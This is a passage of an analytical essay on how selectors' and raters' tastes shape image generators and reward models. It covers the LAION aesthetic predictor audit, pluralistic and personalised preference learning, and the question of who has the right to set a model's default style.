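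| The selected model wins, but the random panel's model does equally well | Having few raters matters more than their taste |

The researchers should repeat the experiment with several looks, including some they expect to be unpopular, because a win for warm film photography alone might only show that people like that look. They should also ask judges whether they would use each picture.

That last question would most directly test Krea's central claim that mixed preferences leave both the fashion lover and the drawing lover unsatisfied. If both say they would happily use the pooled model's picture, the claim is wrong for them, even if each would have preferred a different picture.

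### If most people like the compromise

If the experiment shows that most people like the compromise, Krea's argument fails as a general rule for making users happy, but an opinionated model could still be worth building. Suppose the compromise is worth 0.8 to everybody, on a scale where a person's favourite style is worth 1. A model that only makes line drawings is worth 1 to 20% of people and nothing to the rest. If there can be only one model, the compromise is better, with an average of 0.8 against 0.2.

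But there are already many image generators. If people can pick the one they like best, adding the line-drawing model alongside the compromise model raises the average from 0.8 to 0.84, while adding a second compromise model doesn't change it. So a look that would lose a general vote can be the more useful one to add, if the people who want it can find it.

Popularity may also make a style less useful to some people. A company designing a poster wants people to notice it, and a picture that resembles everyone else's may not stand out, even if viewers find it pleasant. Raters who compare two pictures in isolation don't see how common each style has become.

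Quick votes could also overstate how much people will like the compromise over time. Hume warned that showy beauty can soon grow dull, and researchers could test whether that happens here by giving people each model for a month and then asking which they want to keep. If people tire of the compromise, one-off votes are the wrong measure for developers to rely on. If they don't, there is much less reason to make a distinctive look the default, though it is still worth offering to the minority who want it.

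## How does the selector's own taste enter the model?

Krea deliberately chose a look and said so, but a selector's taste can also enter a model when the selector only means to remove bad pictures. The best-documented example is LAION's aesthetic predictor. In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's development and used it to score about 330,000 artworks.

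### How one developer built the predictor

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher who founded LAION, built the predictor on his own. It converts the list of numbers that CLIP produces for an image into a score. Schuhmann wanted the score to match the answer people would give when asked, "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

He trained it on three sets of rated images.

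| Training set | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA, contest photographs | 255,530 (60%) | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, AI-generated pictures | 146,372 (34%) | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos, logos and other pictures with text | 26,730 (6%) | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers |

Schuhmann made two important choices by eye. One was which kind of network to use. He tried several and chose the simplest, which LAION reports gave the most appealing results "in our subjective view", although others predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. This is easy to defend, because contest photographs aren't much like the web images he wanted to sort, and a network that predicts the ratings well might still sort web images badly. But it meant that he judged the networks by what looked good to him.

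He also chose to count each training set once, again because he liked the results. Every image therefore has the same weight, however many people rated it. A typical contest photograph's score combines 210 votes and an AI picture's only 1.2, so one rating of an AI picture has about 175 times as much influence as one contest vote. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings in the second set, so they supplied roughly 30% of all the scores the predictor learned from.

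Averaging the contest votes discarded more information. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) had kept the full spread of votes on each photograph, and found that voters disagreed most about unconventional ones, such as those using a technique in an innovative way. Suppose 60% of voters give an experimental photograph a 9 and the rest give it a 2, while everyone gives a pleasant sunset a 7. The averages are 6.2 and 7, so the predictor learns to rank the sunset higher, even though most voters preferred the experimental photograph.

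### Which captions pass

Of the 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION's collection, 1.2 billion score at least 4.5 on the predictor, 600 million score at least 5, and 625,000 score at least 6.5. Stable Diffusion's developers used the images that scored 5 or more. Taylor and colleagues examined the 6.5 cut-off because researchers often treat images above it as high quality.

To find out which captions pass, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a word is among the passing images with how common it is overall:

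PMI = log(share of passing captions with the word / share of all captions with the word)

If a word appears in 1% of all captions and 2% of the passing ones, the ratio is 2 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is about 0.69. A PMI of 0 means images with the word pass at the average rate, and a negative PMI means they pass less often.

Images whose captions mention women passed the cut-off more often than chance would predict, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. Images whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians also passed more often than those whose captions mention Jews or Muslims. But only about 1 in 1,900 images in the dataset scores 6.5 or more, and even a caption word with a PMI of 0.69 would raise that chance to only about 1 in 960.

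Captions are also a poor guide to what an image shows. LAION took them from the text that website owners attach to their images, and Buschek and Thorp found in *Models All The Way Down* that owners often write this text for search engines. Taylor and colleagues found that captions with words such as "Caucasian" did worse than those that mention Asian or African people, but this result is hard to interpret because, as they note, people seldom mention that someone is white.

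The passing images come from different websites too. The 25 biggest sources supply 52% of them, compared with 36% at the 4.5 cut-off, and include more sites where photographers and independent artists show or sell their work. If those sites have more portraits of women, pictures of women could pass more often even if the predictor doesn't respond to gender. To separate these explanations, someone would have to change only one thing in a picture, as Xu did with skin tone.

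### Which artworks pass

The museum results are more direct because Taylor and colleagues scored the pictures themselves. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or more. The table shows most of the museum's larger departments.

| Department | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 of 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.41 | 15 of 6,685 |
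| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 13 of 60,889 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 of 30,597 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 49 of 12,292 |
| Arms and Armor | 4.82 | 0 of 7,260 |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 4.73 | 1 of 865 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 of 6,191 |
| Medieval Art | 4.70 | 0 of 6,887 |
| Egyptian Art | 4.65 | 0 of 13,269 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 of 13,054 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 4.41 | 0 of 6,093 |
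| Greek and Roman Art | 4.30 | 0 of 30,011 |

Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these scores, meaning that white, Western taste sets the standard. Japanese woodblock prints make up 60 of the 177 top images, and they connect this exception to a long Western fascination with "eastern" art.

The predictor may instead give low scores to photographs of objects, which would explain the table at least as well. Medieval art, which is mostly European, had no passing images either, and its median is slightly below that of African, ancient American and Oceanian art. Greek and Roman art came last, though Western critics have admired it for centuries. These departments contain many statues, pots and coins. Taylor and colleagues accept that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the result. A fairer test would compare only paintings, such as Persian miniatures and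 European portraits.

Their third dataset, WikiArt, avoids much of this problem. It contains 81,444 pictures, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. About 5.9% of the realist pictures scored 6.5 or more, compared with 0.5% of the cubist ones and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, as did 1 of the 762 by Pablo Picasso.

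Much of the difference in pass rates between cityscapes (11.7%) and portraits (4.9%) or landscapes (3.8%) comes from two French painters of cities, Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. Of Blanchard's 170 pictures, 168 passed. If WikiArt classes all of both painters' pictures as cityscapes, only 3.9% of the other cityscapes pass. The predictor apparently responds to something these two painters have in common rather than to cities in general.

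A high cut-off also turns small differences in score into large differences in who passes. The median realist picture scores 5.87 and the median cubist one 5.50, but realist pictures are 11 times as likely to reach 6.5. At the cut-off of 5 that Stable Diffusion's developers used, most of the cubist pictures would pass, but more than half of the abstract ones would fail. At 4.5, the cut-off the LongCat team used, most images in every museum department in the table except the last two would pass.

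### Did the founder's taste cause these patterns?

Taylor and colleagues write that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste, and suggest this may be why it favours realistic Western and Japanese art. The records show that he relied on his taste, but not that his taste caused any particular pattern. He didn't cast the contest votes, and nothing in the audit shows that he prefers Cortès to Picasso. The contest voters may have preferred realistic pictures, or the predictor may have learned to favour them because most of its training images were photographs.

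To find out, researchers could train the networks Schuhmann rejected on the same ratings and repeat the audit. If those networks also scored Cortès far above Picasso, his choice of network wasn't the cause. It would also help to audit a later version of the predictor, which Thoukydidis and hlky describe in *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*. hlky retrained it on the same three datasets with a different version of CLIP, so any pattern that disappeared would probably have come from CLIP rather than the raters.

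Taylor and colleagues worked from public records, including an unlisted video they found through an old chat message. They acknowledge that these records don't show why Schuhmann chose those three datasets. He seems to have regarded the predictor as provisional. In the video, he encourages others to try different networks and larger datasets, and asks for volunteers to recreate some of his code that he can't find.

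The audit also can't show how much current generators depend on the predictor. The LongCat team still used it in 2025, but Baidu's developers trained their own predictor, and many companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to know whether they use it. For example, Stability AI mentions "filtered publicly available data" in its description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 but doesn't name the filter.

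### Recruiting, instructing and dropping raters

A selector's taste can enter any model, deliberately or not, through whom they recruit, what they tell the raters, which ratings they drop and whom they ask to judge the result.

Selectors often recruit whoever is easiest to reach. Caldas Vianna (2023), in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, points out that anyone can use public rating sites, but most people who do are already interested in AI-generated images and know where to vote. Hiring raters changes the group but doesn't make it representative. The developers of the reward model ImageReward hired raters through a professional company, and most of them had university degrees. Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active reviewers on the contest site that supplied LAION's photographs. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

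Explicit instructions, like Meta's guideline against monochrome, can influence what people think they are judging, and so can the setting. LAION treated the contest votes as ratings of how much people liked an image, but the voters were comparing entries on a set theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs in contests about unpleasant emotions like fear tended to get lower scores, so a model that learns from the scores without the themes may learn that a frightening picture is a bad one.

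Dropped ratings are harder to notice, because the dataset doesn't show what is missing. A selector may drop them by averaging, by rejecting raters who disagree with a panel, or by keeping only the most popular output. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, the answer in the third position won on 14 of 107 prompts, but at least two of the three participants accepted it on 73. A developer who kept only the winners would lose 80% of the approvals that third-position answers received.

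### When the same people train and judge a model

If the people whose taste guided the training also judge the finished model, they will probably overstate how much everyone else will like it. We can estimate the size of this error from the private share of taste, a measure psychologists use for faces and paintings.

Suppose one person chooses all the training images, and tuning raises that person's average liking for the outputs by 1 point. Some of the gain comes from qualities that people generally like. The rest comes from the selector's individual preferences, and since some people share these and others dislike the same things, that part averages out to zero across everyone else. If tuning pushes equally hard toward anything the selector likes, then

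average gain for other people = (1 − private share) × gain for the selector

With the estimates from Leder and colleagues, other people would gain 0.64 points for faces but only 0.26 for abstract paintings. A selector who relied only on their own judgment of the paintings would overstate others' improvement almost fourfold.

A panel reduces the problem if its members have different tastes, because their preferences partly cancel out, but it helps much less if the developer recruited them for a shared taste. Testing the model on new prompts doesn't solve the problem unless the developer also finds new judges, recruited in a different way, because the same people will apply the same taste to the new pictures.

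The same circularity can arise when a predictor scores the images. Researchers have used LAION's predictor both to select training images and to grade generated ones, in one case by counting how many outputs scored above 6.5. A generator trained on images that the predictor scores highly should do well on that test, even if users notice no improvement.

Sometimes the selector's own verdict is the right one. If Krea wants to know whether a model has the look its in-house raters were after, those raters are the best people to ask. Their approval misleads only when it is taken as evidence that people in general will like the model.

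### Training on different groups of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared language models tuned on different groups' ratings. They used a chatbot without safety filters to answer prompts about gender. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 people each rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Every group rated answers from the same pool of 1,761, so differences between groups didn't come from giving them different material.

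Ali and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The researchers describe these gaps as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

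The way they combined the ratings had a larger effect on toxicity. This table shows how much each method reduced it compared with the untuned models.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

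The gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority is 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. The last row is less informative than it looks because raters disagreed about 85% of the time, so requiring full agreement left very little training data. But averaging, like majority voting, reduces each answer to one rating, and it did much better, probably because an average retains some of a minority's strong objection. If two people rate an answer 2 out of 5 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

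The study has its own judging problem, because GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, scored the outputs of all the tuned models. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but experts have their own standard. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, so the groups applied different standards. The white and liberal participants' standards may be closer to GPT-4o-mini's. To find out whether each group gets a model it considers better, the researchers would need to ask the groups to judge the models.

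People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. A developer who recruits by gender or politics may therefore shift the average slightly, but won't get raters who share one standard. The effect could be larger or smaller for pictures, which raters judge on style rather than offence.

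### Does it help to declare the taste?

According to Taylor and colleagues, the documentation for the second LAION training set warns that the raters were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably in the United States and Europe, whose preferences would lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Buschek and Thorp quote another warning, that the preferences of a "handful of users" dominate the dataset.

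Such warnings can only help if they stay with the data, and these were lost as other people reused the ratings. LAION used its predictor to select images and presented them as having "high visual quality". The predictor's documentation, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, describes the score as how much people like an image on average, without identifying those people. Researchers then used a score of 6.5 as a general test of quality.

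When the selector's taste does enter the model, I think the selection does less harm if it is declared than if it is given a neutral label. Another developer who knows that 50 enthusiasts supplied much of the data can recruit other raters or use a different predictor. A user who wants cubist pictures can look for another generator instead of concluding that AI is bad at cubism.

Taylor and colleagues recommend replacing general measures of "aesthetics" with descriptions of what a score measures. They suggest that LAION's predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism, but this label doesn't quite fit their results. Woodblock prints outnumber photographs by four to one among the top museum images, and the museum's European paintings were about seven times as likely to pass as its photographs. Even a precise label can mislead, so developers should test it before publishing it.

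Selectors also can't declare preferences they don't know about. Schuhmann could have published every choice he made without knowing that captions about women pass more often, which took an audit of 1.2 billion captions to discover.

Disclosing the selector's taste is less helpful to people who never chose the model. A filter that removes abstract art removes just as much of it when the developer discloses this. Artists can also be harmed when a filter keeps their images. Independent artists and photographers supplied a disproportionate share of the top-scoring images, and Taylor and colleagues worry that these artists are losing work to generators that learned from their pictures without their consent. Telling them that the filter favours their style wouldn't solve that problem.

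Companies may not want to declare their taste. Taylor and colleagues point out that a company trying to prove its model is the best has little reason to admit that different models suit different purposes. Even if every company declared its taste, a user who disliked the usual look would benefit only if at least one of them had chosen a different one.

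## Can one model serve several tastes?

If one model could serve several tastes, a user who dislikes the usual look wouldn't have to wait for a company to choose a different look. In the earlier fashion example, 60% of people want a bold photograph (F) and 40% want a line drawing (M). Each person values their favourite style at 1 and the opposite style at 0. Suppose everyone values the glossy compromise (G) at only 0.4. The table shows the average value of one picture to each group.

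| What the model shows | Fans of F (60%) | Fans of M (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always F | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always G | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F 60% of the time, M 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Each person's favourite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the model knows nothing about the user and returns only one picture, always showing F gives the highest average, but the minority gets nothing. Knowing each person's favourite would help far more.

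But a model can get most of that gain without knowing who the user is, as long as the user can choose from several pictures. Suppose it makes four, picking each one's style independently with the same 60–40 odds. All four are drawings 0.4⁴ of the time, or about 3%, so 97% of the majority, who prefer F, see their favourite at least once. None are drawings 0.6⁴ of the time, or about 13%, so 87% of the minority, who prefer M, see theirs. The average value of the best picture is 0.93.

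This works less well for rare tastes. If a style makes up 5% of the output, a user who wants it will find it among four pictures only 19% of the time. Users can ask for the style in the prompt, or show an example to a model that accepts style references, such as Krea 2. Otherwise, the developer has to find out what different people like.

### Predicting a range of scores

One approach is to train a reward model that detects disagreement. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, each output gets a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

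P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer A. If both are 2, it predicts only 64%. Training adjusts the means and the standard deviations to make the recorded votes as likely as possible.

Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. This can reproduce the votes in the fashion example, which no set of single scores could. Suppose F scores 1 with 60% probability and M scores 1 with 40% probability, and each scores 0 otherwise. G always scores 0.4 and the dull image, X, always scores 0.2. If we draw each image's score at random and split ties evenly, every comparison matches the earlier table. However, the votes would fit just as well if G, the compromise,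 always scored 0.9, so the model still doesn't measure how much people like it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers. They told some raters to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer harmless ones, but didn't tell the model which instruction each rater had followed. They measured hidden disagreement by calculating the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers themselves. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 with only the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 with only the harmlessness ratings, and 0.53 with both. The lower share for the combined ratings showed that they followed different standards.

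The developer still has to decide how to handle outputs with a wide range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest inspecting these outputs by hand, or cautiously ranking outputs by the low end of their range. They tested the cautious rule on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The version with evenly spaced scores ranked the harmful answer higher 32% of the time when it used the average, and 13% when it used the bottom 1% of the range.

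Caution makes sense when answers could be harmful, but with pictures it favours the compromise. F and M can both score 0, while G never scores below 0.4, so ranking by the low end picks G. With the same votes, ranking by the average picks F, and ranking by the 90th percentile ties F and M for first.

### Choosing a jury

A range of scores shows how many people disagree but not who they are. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) made this objection to earlier methods and proposed modelling each rater separately. They were working on software that detects toxic comments, where a developer might want to give more influence to the people a comment targets.

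The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain ethnic mix. The system randomly picks raters from the dataset who match it, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and takes the median result.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for the system. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries that a large toxicity dataset implicitly creates. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system also predicted individual jurors' responses more accurately than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

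Jury learning leaves the most important choice, who sits on the jury, entirely to the selector, but other people can see that choice and test what difference it makes. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. For instance, if seven fans of F and five fans of M vote on the fashion pictures, replacing two fans of F with fans of M is enough to make M win.

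A jury still reaches one verdict, though, so the fans of M get nothing if F keeps winning.

### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to protect minorities directly. Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. In outline, the sorting starts with rough reward models, estimates which one best explains each rater's choices, retrains the models on the raters assigned to them, and repeats. The generator then learns to maximise

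the smallest, across all groups, of (average score for the group − λ × KL divergence from the starting model)

In the fashion example, ignoring the KL penalty, the model under this rule would show F and M equally often, which gives each group 0.5. If G were worth more than 0.5, the model would always show G. The size of the groups makes no difference. If only 1% of people liked line drawings, half the pictures would still be line drawings, and the average would be 0.5 instead of the 0.99 from always showing F.

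Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a generator tuned on one pooled reward model must fall short of the best model for any sufficiently distinct group. The minimum shortfall is proportional to

difference from the other groups × (1 − group's share of the votes)

With two groups, the difference is the same for both, so the guaranteed shortfall is 1.5 times as large for a 40% minority as for a 60% majority. The paper calls this an impossibility result, but it doesn't establish that the loss is large enough for users to notice.

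One of their experiments used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. Most raters wanted positive reviews, and a minority wanted short ones. Ordinary training on their pooled preferences produced positive reviews and ignored length. This is an easier problem than the fashion example because a short, positive review would please both groups, whereas no picture is both a bold photograph and a line drawing.

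The developer has to choose the number of groups and the zero point of each group's scale. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so adding ten points to all of one group's scores would make that group look well served, and training would give it no weight. One solution is to measure each group's gain over the starting model, but a group that already liked that model would then look badly served.

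*MPO* (2025) criticises the method as unstable and compute-intensive, since it requires several reward models and a round of reinforcement learning that balances competing goals. It proposes combining preferences after training, in a step that needs less compute.

### Predicting one person's taste

A personalised reward model predicts what a particular user will like instead of what raters like on average. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called PAMELA, trained on about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images. The images came from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, to limit obvious faults. About 200 people rated images on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", and 15 of them rated each image.

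PAMELA predicts a user's rating of a picture from the picture, the prompt, a description of the picture's content and style, and facts about the user such as age and gender. It also uses a separate list of numbers for each user in the training data, which training adjusts to better predict that person's ratings. The training data include existing ratings of artworks and photographs.

A new user has no such list, so they first rate 15 images. PAMELA represents each image as a vector, which is a list of numbers describing it, and calculates

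profile = sum of (rating × image vector) / sum of ratings

It compares this profile with those of the training users, finds the five most similar people, and blends their lists of numbers, giving more weight to closer matches. This measures taste fairly bluntly, because a picture with a low rating still pulls the profile toward itself, only less strongly than one with a high rating. Someone whose taste resembles nobody's in the training data is still matched to the five nearest people, so the choice of original raters limits which tastes the model can represent.

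Maerten and colleagues tested PAMELA on 27 new users. For each pair of images, they checked whether the model gave the higher score to the image the user had rated higher. They also tested how well it predicted average ratings. Q-Align, in the table, is a general model for scoring image quality.

| Scorer | One person's choices | Average preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
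| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| Q-Align (aesthetics) | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| LAION's predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |

The researchers then used PAMELA to improve pictures. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, a generator turned them into images, and the prompt PAMELA scored highest became the starting point for the next round. Six users compared the results in 7,650 pairs without knowing how each picture had been made. The last column shows the chance of beating the original picture, calculated from the study's Elo scores.

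| Picture | Elo score | Chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to another user's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Original | 1016 | – |
| Tuned to HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned to Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Viewers would choose a picture tuned to their own taste over one tuned to someone else's about 54% of the time, so personalisation helped only slightly. All six users were in the training data, so the study doesn't test whether 15 ratings are enough to make pictures that a new user prefers.

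HPSv3 predicted people's choices almost as well as PAMELA, yet optimising for its scores made pictures worse. A reward model can rank ordinary pictures fairly well and still give high scores to unusual ones that nobody likes, and optimisation then pushes the generator towards those.

Optimising for one person's taste can also override their prompt. A prompt for concrete walls with fiddle-leaf figs became a "city street" for one user and a "mystical forest" for another, although the researchers had told the language model to keep the content the same.

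### Why the gain is small

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because people often like two pictures about equally and the slider forces a tiny difference between their ratings. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar ratings, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 improved too, and the gap between the two models widened only slightly.

We can estimate how much personalisation could improve predictions by adjusting the earlier calculation for abstract paintings to account for noise in people's ratings. People's own repeated ratings correlated at about 0.71, so we multiply the correlation between a shared score and one person's liking by √0.71. A perfect shared score would then predict about 64% of one person's choices, and a perfect personal score about 82%. The 64% is close to HPSv3's 64.3%, but this may be a coincidence, since generated images aren't abstract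 paintings. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, inconsistent ratings aren't the main reason PAMELA gained only two points.

A more direct test uses pairs on which users disagree. Any shared score can get only about half of these right, because it gives the same answer to people who chose different pictures. PAMELA got 61.4% right for users in its training data, but only 55.2% for new users, whose tastes it inferred from 15 ratings each.

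The two-point gain might not come from personalisation at all. PAMELA had trained on about 50,000 ratings of pictures from the same two generators, while Maerten and colleagues used HPSv3 as its developers released it. They also tried removing the users' individual lists of numbers from PAMELA. Averaged over its three sources of ratings, accuracy for known users fell from 73.1% to 71.2%, but accuracy for new users rose from 70.6% to 71.9%. Blending the tastes of five similar people seems to have made predictions for new users slightly worse. (The 66.3% is also the best of 11 reported settings on the test data. With ten ratings instead of 15, and still five similar people, accuracy was 63.8%, below HPSv3's.)

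Demographic facts weren't a good substitute. Removing them reduced accuracy for new users by only 0.3 points and slightly improved it for known ones. When the researchers tuned pictures for different age groups, those for younger people were more saturated. This shows what PAMELA predicts about young people, not what a particular young person wants.

### Methods with larger gains

Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, report a much larger improvement with a model called PIGReward. It writes an explanation of each of a user's past choices, then uses the explanations to work out that user's criteria, such as realism or imaginative detail, and scores new images on them. Developers don't have to fix the criteria in advance or retrain the model for each person.

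PIGReward predicted 84.9% of choices on its researchers' own benchmark of 75 people, compared with 67.9% for the best general model. The researchers removed sets of images that were unlikely to divide people, which favours personalisation. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model can recognise different tastes, but it exaggerates how often the ability would matter. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 106 comparisons, which is too few for a precise estimate, though a 17-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

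On Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's choices between generated images, PIGReward scored 63.8% and the best general model 59.9%. Even that gap may overstate PIGReward's advantage, because PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, scored only 51.0% in this comparison, whereas Ma and colleagues report 72.8% for HPSv3 on pairs from the same dataset.

In October 2026, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, described a method that needs only a short list of weights for each user. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style, palette and mood. The researchers compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained a model to score any image on each one. A user's personal score is then

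r(image) = w₁ × s₁(image) + w₂ × s₂(image) + … + w₅₀ × s₅₀(image)

where the s values are the image's scores and the w values are the user's weights. The method fits the weights to the user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Each weight is the sum of a shared value and a personal adjustment, with a penalty for large adjustments, so someone with few recorded choices gets a score close to the average. The dimensions limit what the method can learn, since no set of weights can express a preference for something that none of the 50 scores measures.

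Bai and colleagues tested the method on the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices. It predicted about 77% of their held-out choices, 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more than using the same weights for everyone, depending on how much history each user had. This is the best evidence so far that personal weights help predict real people's choices. But 390 of these users had more than 60 pairs for training, far more than most people would supply before using an image generator. If pairs from the same prompt ended up in both training and test data, some of the gain could reflect what a user wanted that day rather than a lasting taste.

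Two other results in the same paper don't come from real users' judgements. For one, the researchers generated the choices of five synthetic users from a weighted sum of scores. The method predicted about 90% of these choices, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single scorer, which shows that it can learn a taste that takes exactly the form it assumes.

In the other, Bai and colleagues used the 631 users' personal scores to guide Stable Diffusion 3.5 by adjusting its starting noise. The personalised pictures won 63.0% of comparisons with ordinary ones. However, the judge was GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, which had written a description of each user's taste from ten of their past choices. None of the users saw the pictures. Pictures made by adding a written profile to the prompt won 55.7% of comparisons, so a text description may provide some of the benefit with much less computation.

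### When a taste changes

A personalised model can narrow what one person sees, much as pooled training narrows what everyone sees. Suppose a user chooses photographs over gouaches 60% of the time, perhaps because she wants different things on different days. Her personal reward model will score photographs 0.4 points higher. If a generator starts with equal shares of each and trains on her score, it will show her photographs 88% of the time with λ at 0.2, and almost always with λ at 0.05.

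Her later choices will then mostly be between photographs, so they will provide little evidence that she has come to like gouache. Nora would likewise keep getting glossy pictures instead of the drawings she could learn to enjoy. Bai and colleagues warn that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences, and that a user's history and weights could reveal sensitive information. None of these studies followed users long enough to show whether their tastes narrowed.

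A developer could reduce the risk by making one picture in every four without the personal score. The other three would still suit the user's usual taste, and her reactions to the fourth would show whether that taste had changed. It would also help to let her inspect and reset her profile, which is easier when the profile consists of written criteria, like PIGReward's, than when it consists of 50 numerical weights.

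### Pictures for other people

Personalisation serves the person who requests the picture, but other people may have to look at it. Suppose everyone in the fashion example makes posters in their own favourite style. Then 60% of the posters are photographs and 40% are drawings, and passers-by see a mixture worth 0.52 to them on average, no better than if a model had picked each style at random in the same proportions. Passers-by also can't choose the best of four.

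Someone making a picture for an audience could ask the model to match the audience's taste instead of their own. The illustrator of a children's book, for example, might want pictures that children like rather than pictures she likes. The model would then need ratings from children, and if they disagreed, the illustrator would have to decide which of them the book was for.

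## Who has the right to set the default?

Even a model that can serve several tastes needs a default for people who type a short prompt and leave the settings alone. The political philosopher David Estlund thinks that knowing better than others does not by itself give someone the right to decide for them. On that view, a developer who could find Hume's true judges would still have to justify letting them choose the default.

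### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which ones are. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority, by which he means the moral power to require other people to act. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about surgery than her patient does, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

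We could try to fill the gap with a rule that those who know best should govern. Estlund replies that if one religion is true, this rule would put its followers in charge of everybody, including people who sincerely doubt it. He proposes instead that a justification for authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, and that a point of view can qualify even if it is mistaken. Some points of view don't qualify, so if someone objects to a law because they believe their race should rule the others, the objection has no weight.

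The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, and that if it is arrogant to do this because you know better, it is more arrogant to do it when you don't. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he also suspects that Estlund's standard is close to circular. Estlund agrees in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people around, and argues that some bosses are legitimate, but not because they know best.

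Caplan's point matters for image generators because pooling all raters' votes to set the default needs as much justification as letting a panel of artists set it. If 60% of raters prefer photographs and the default is therefore a photograph, the majority has chosen for the other 40%.

### Does it matter that users can leave?

A default style doesn't require anyone to do anything. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund objects to experts who coerce others into obeying, and Midjourney can't coerce anyone into liking its pictures. Someone who subscribes because they like the look is more like a patient who has chosen a doctor, so the company doesn't have to show that its taste is acceptable to everyone.

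But the user may not know that there was a choice. Estlund rejects John Locke's idea that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, because they could then consent without realising it. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that a generator has a default aesthetic can enjoy using it for years without agreeing to that default. This doesn't make the default illegitimate, because nobody is forcing them to use the generator, but it is a good reason to tell them about the default.

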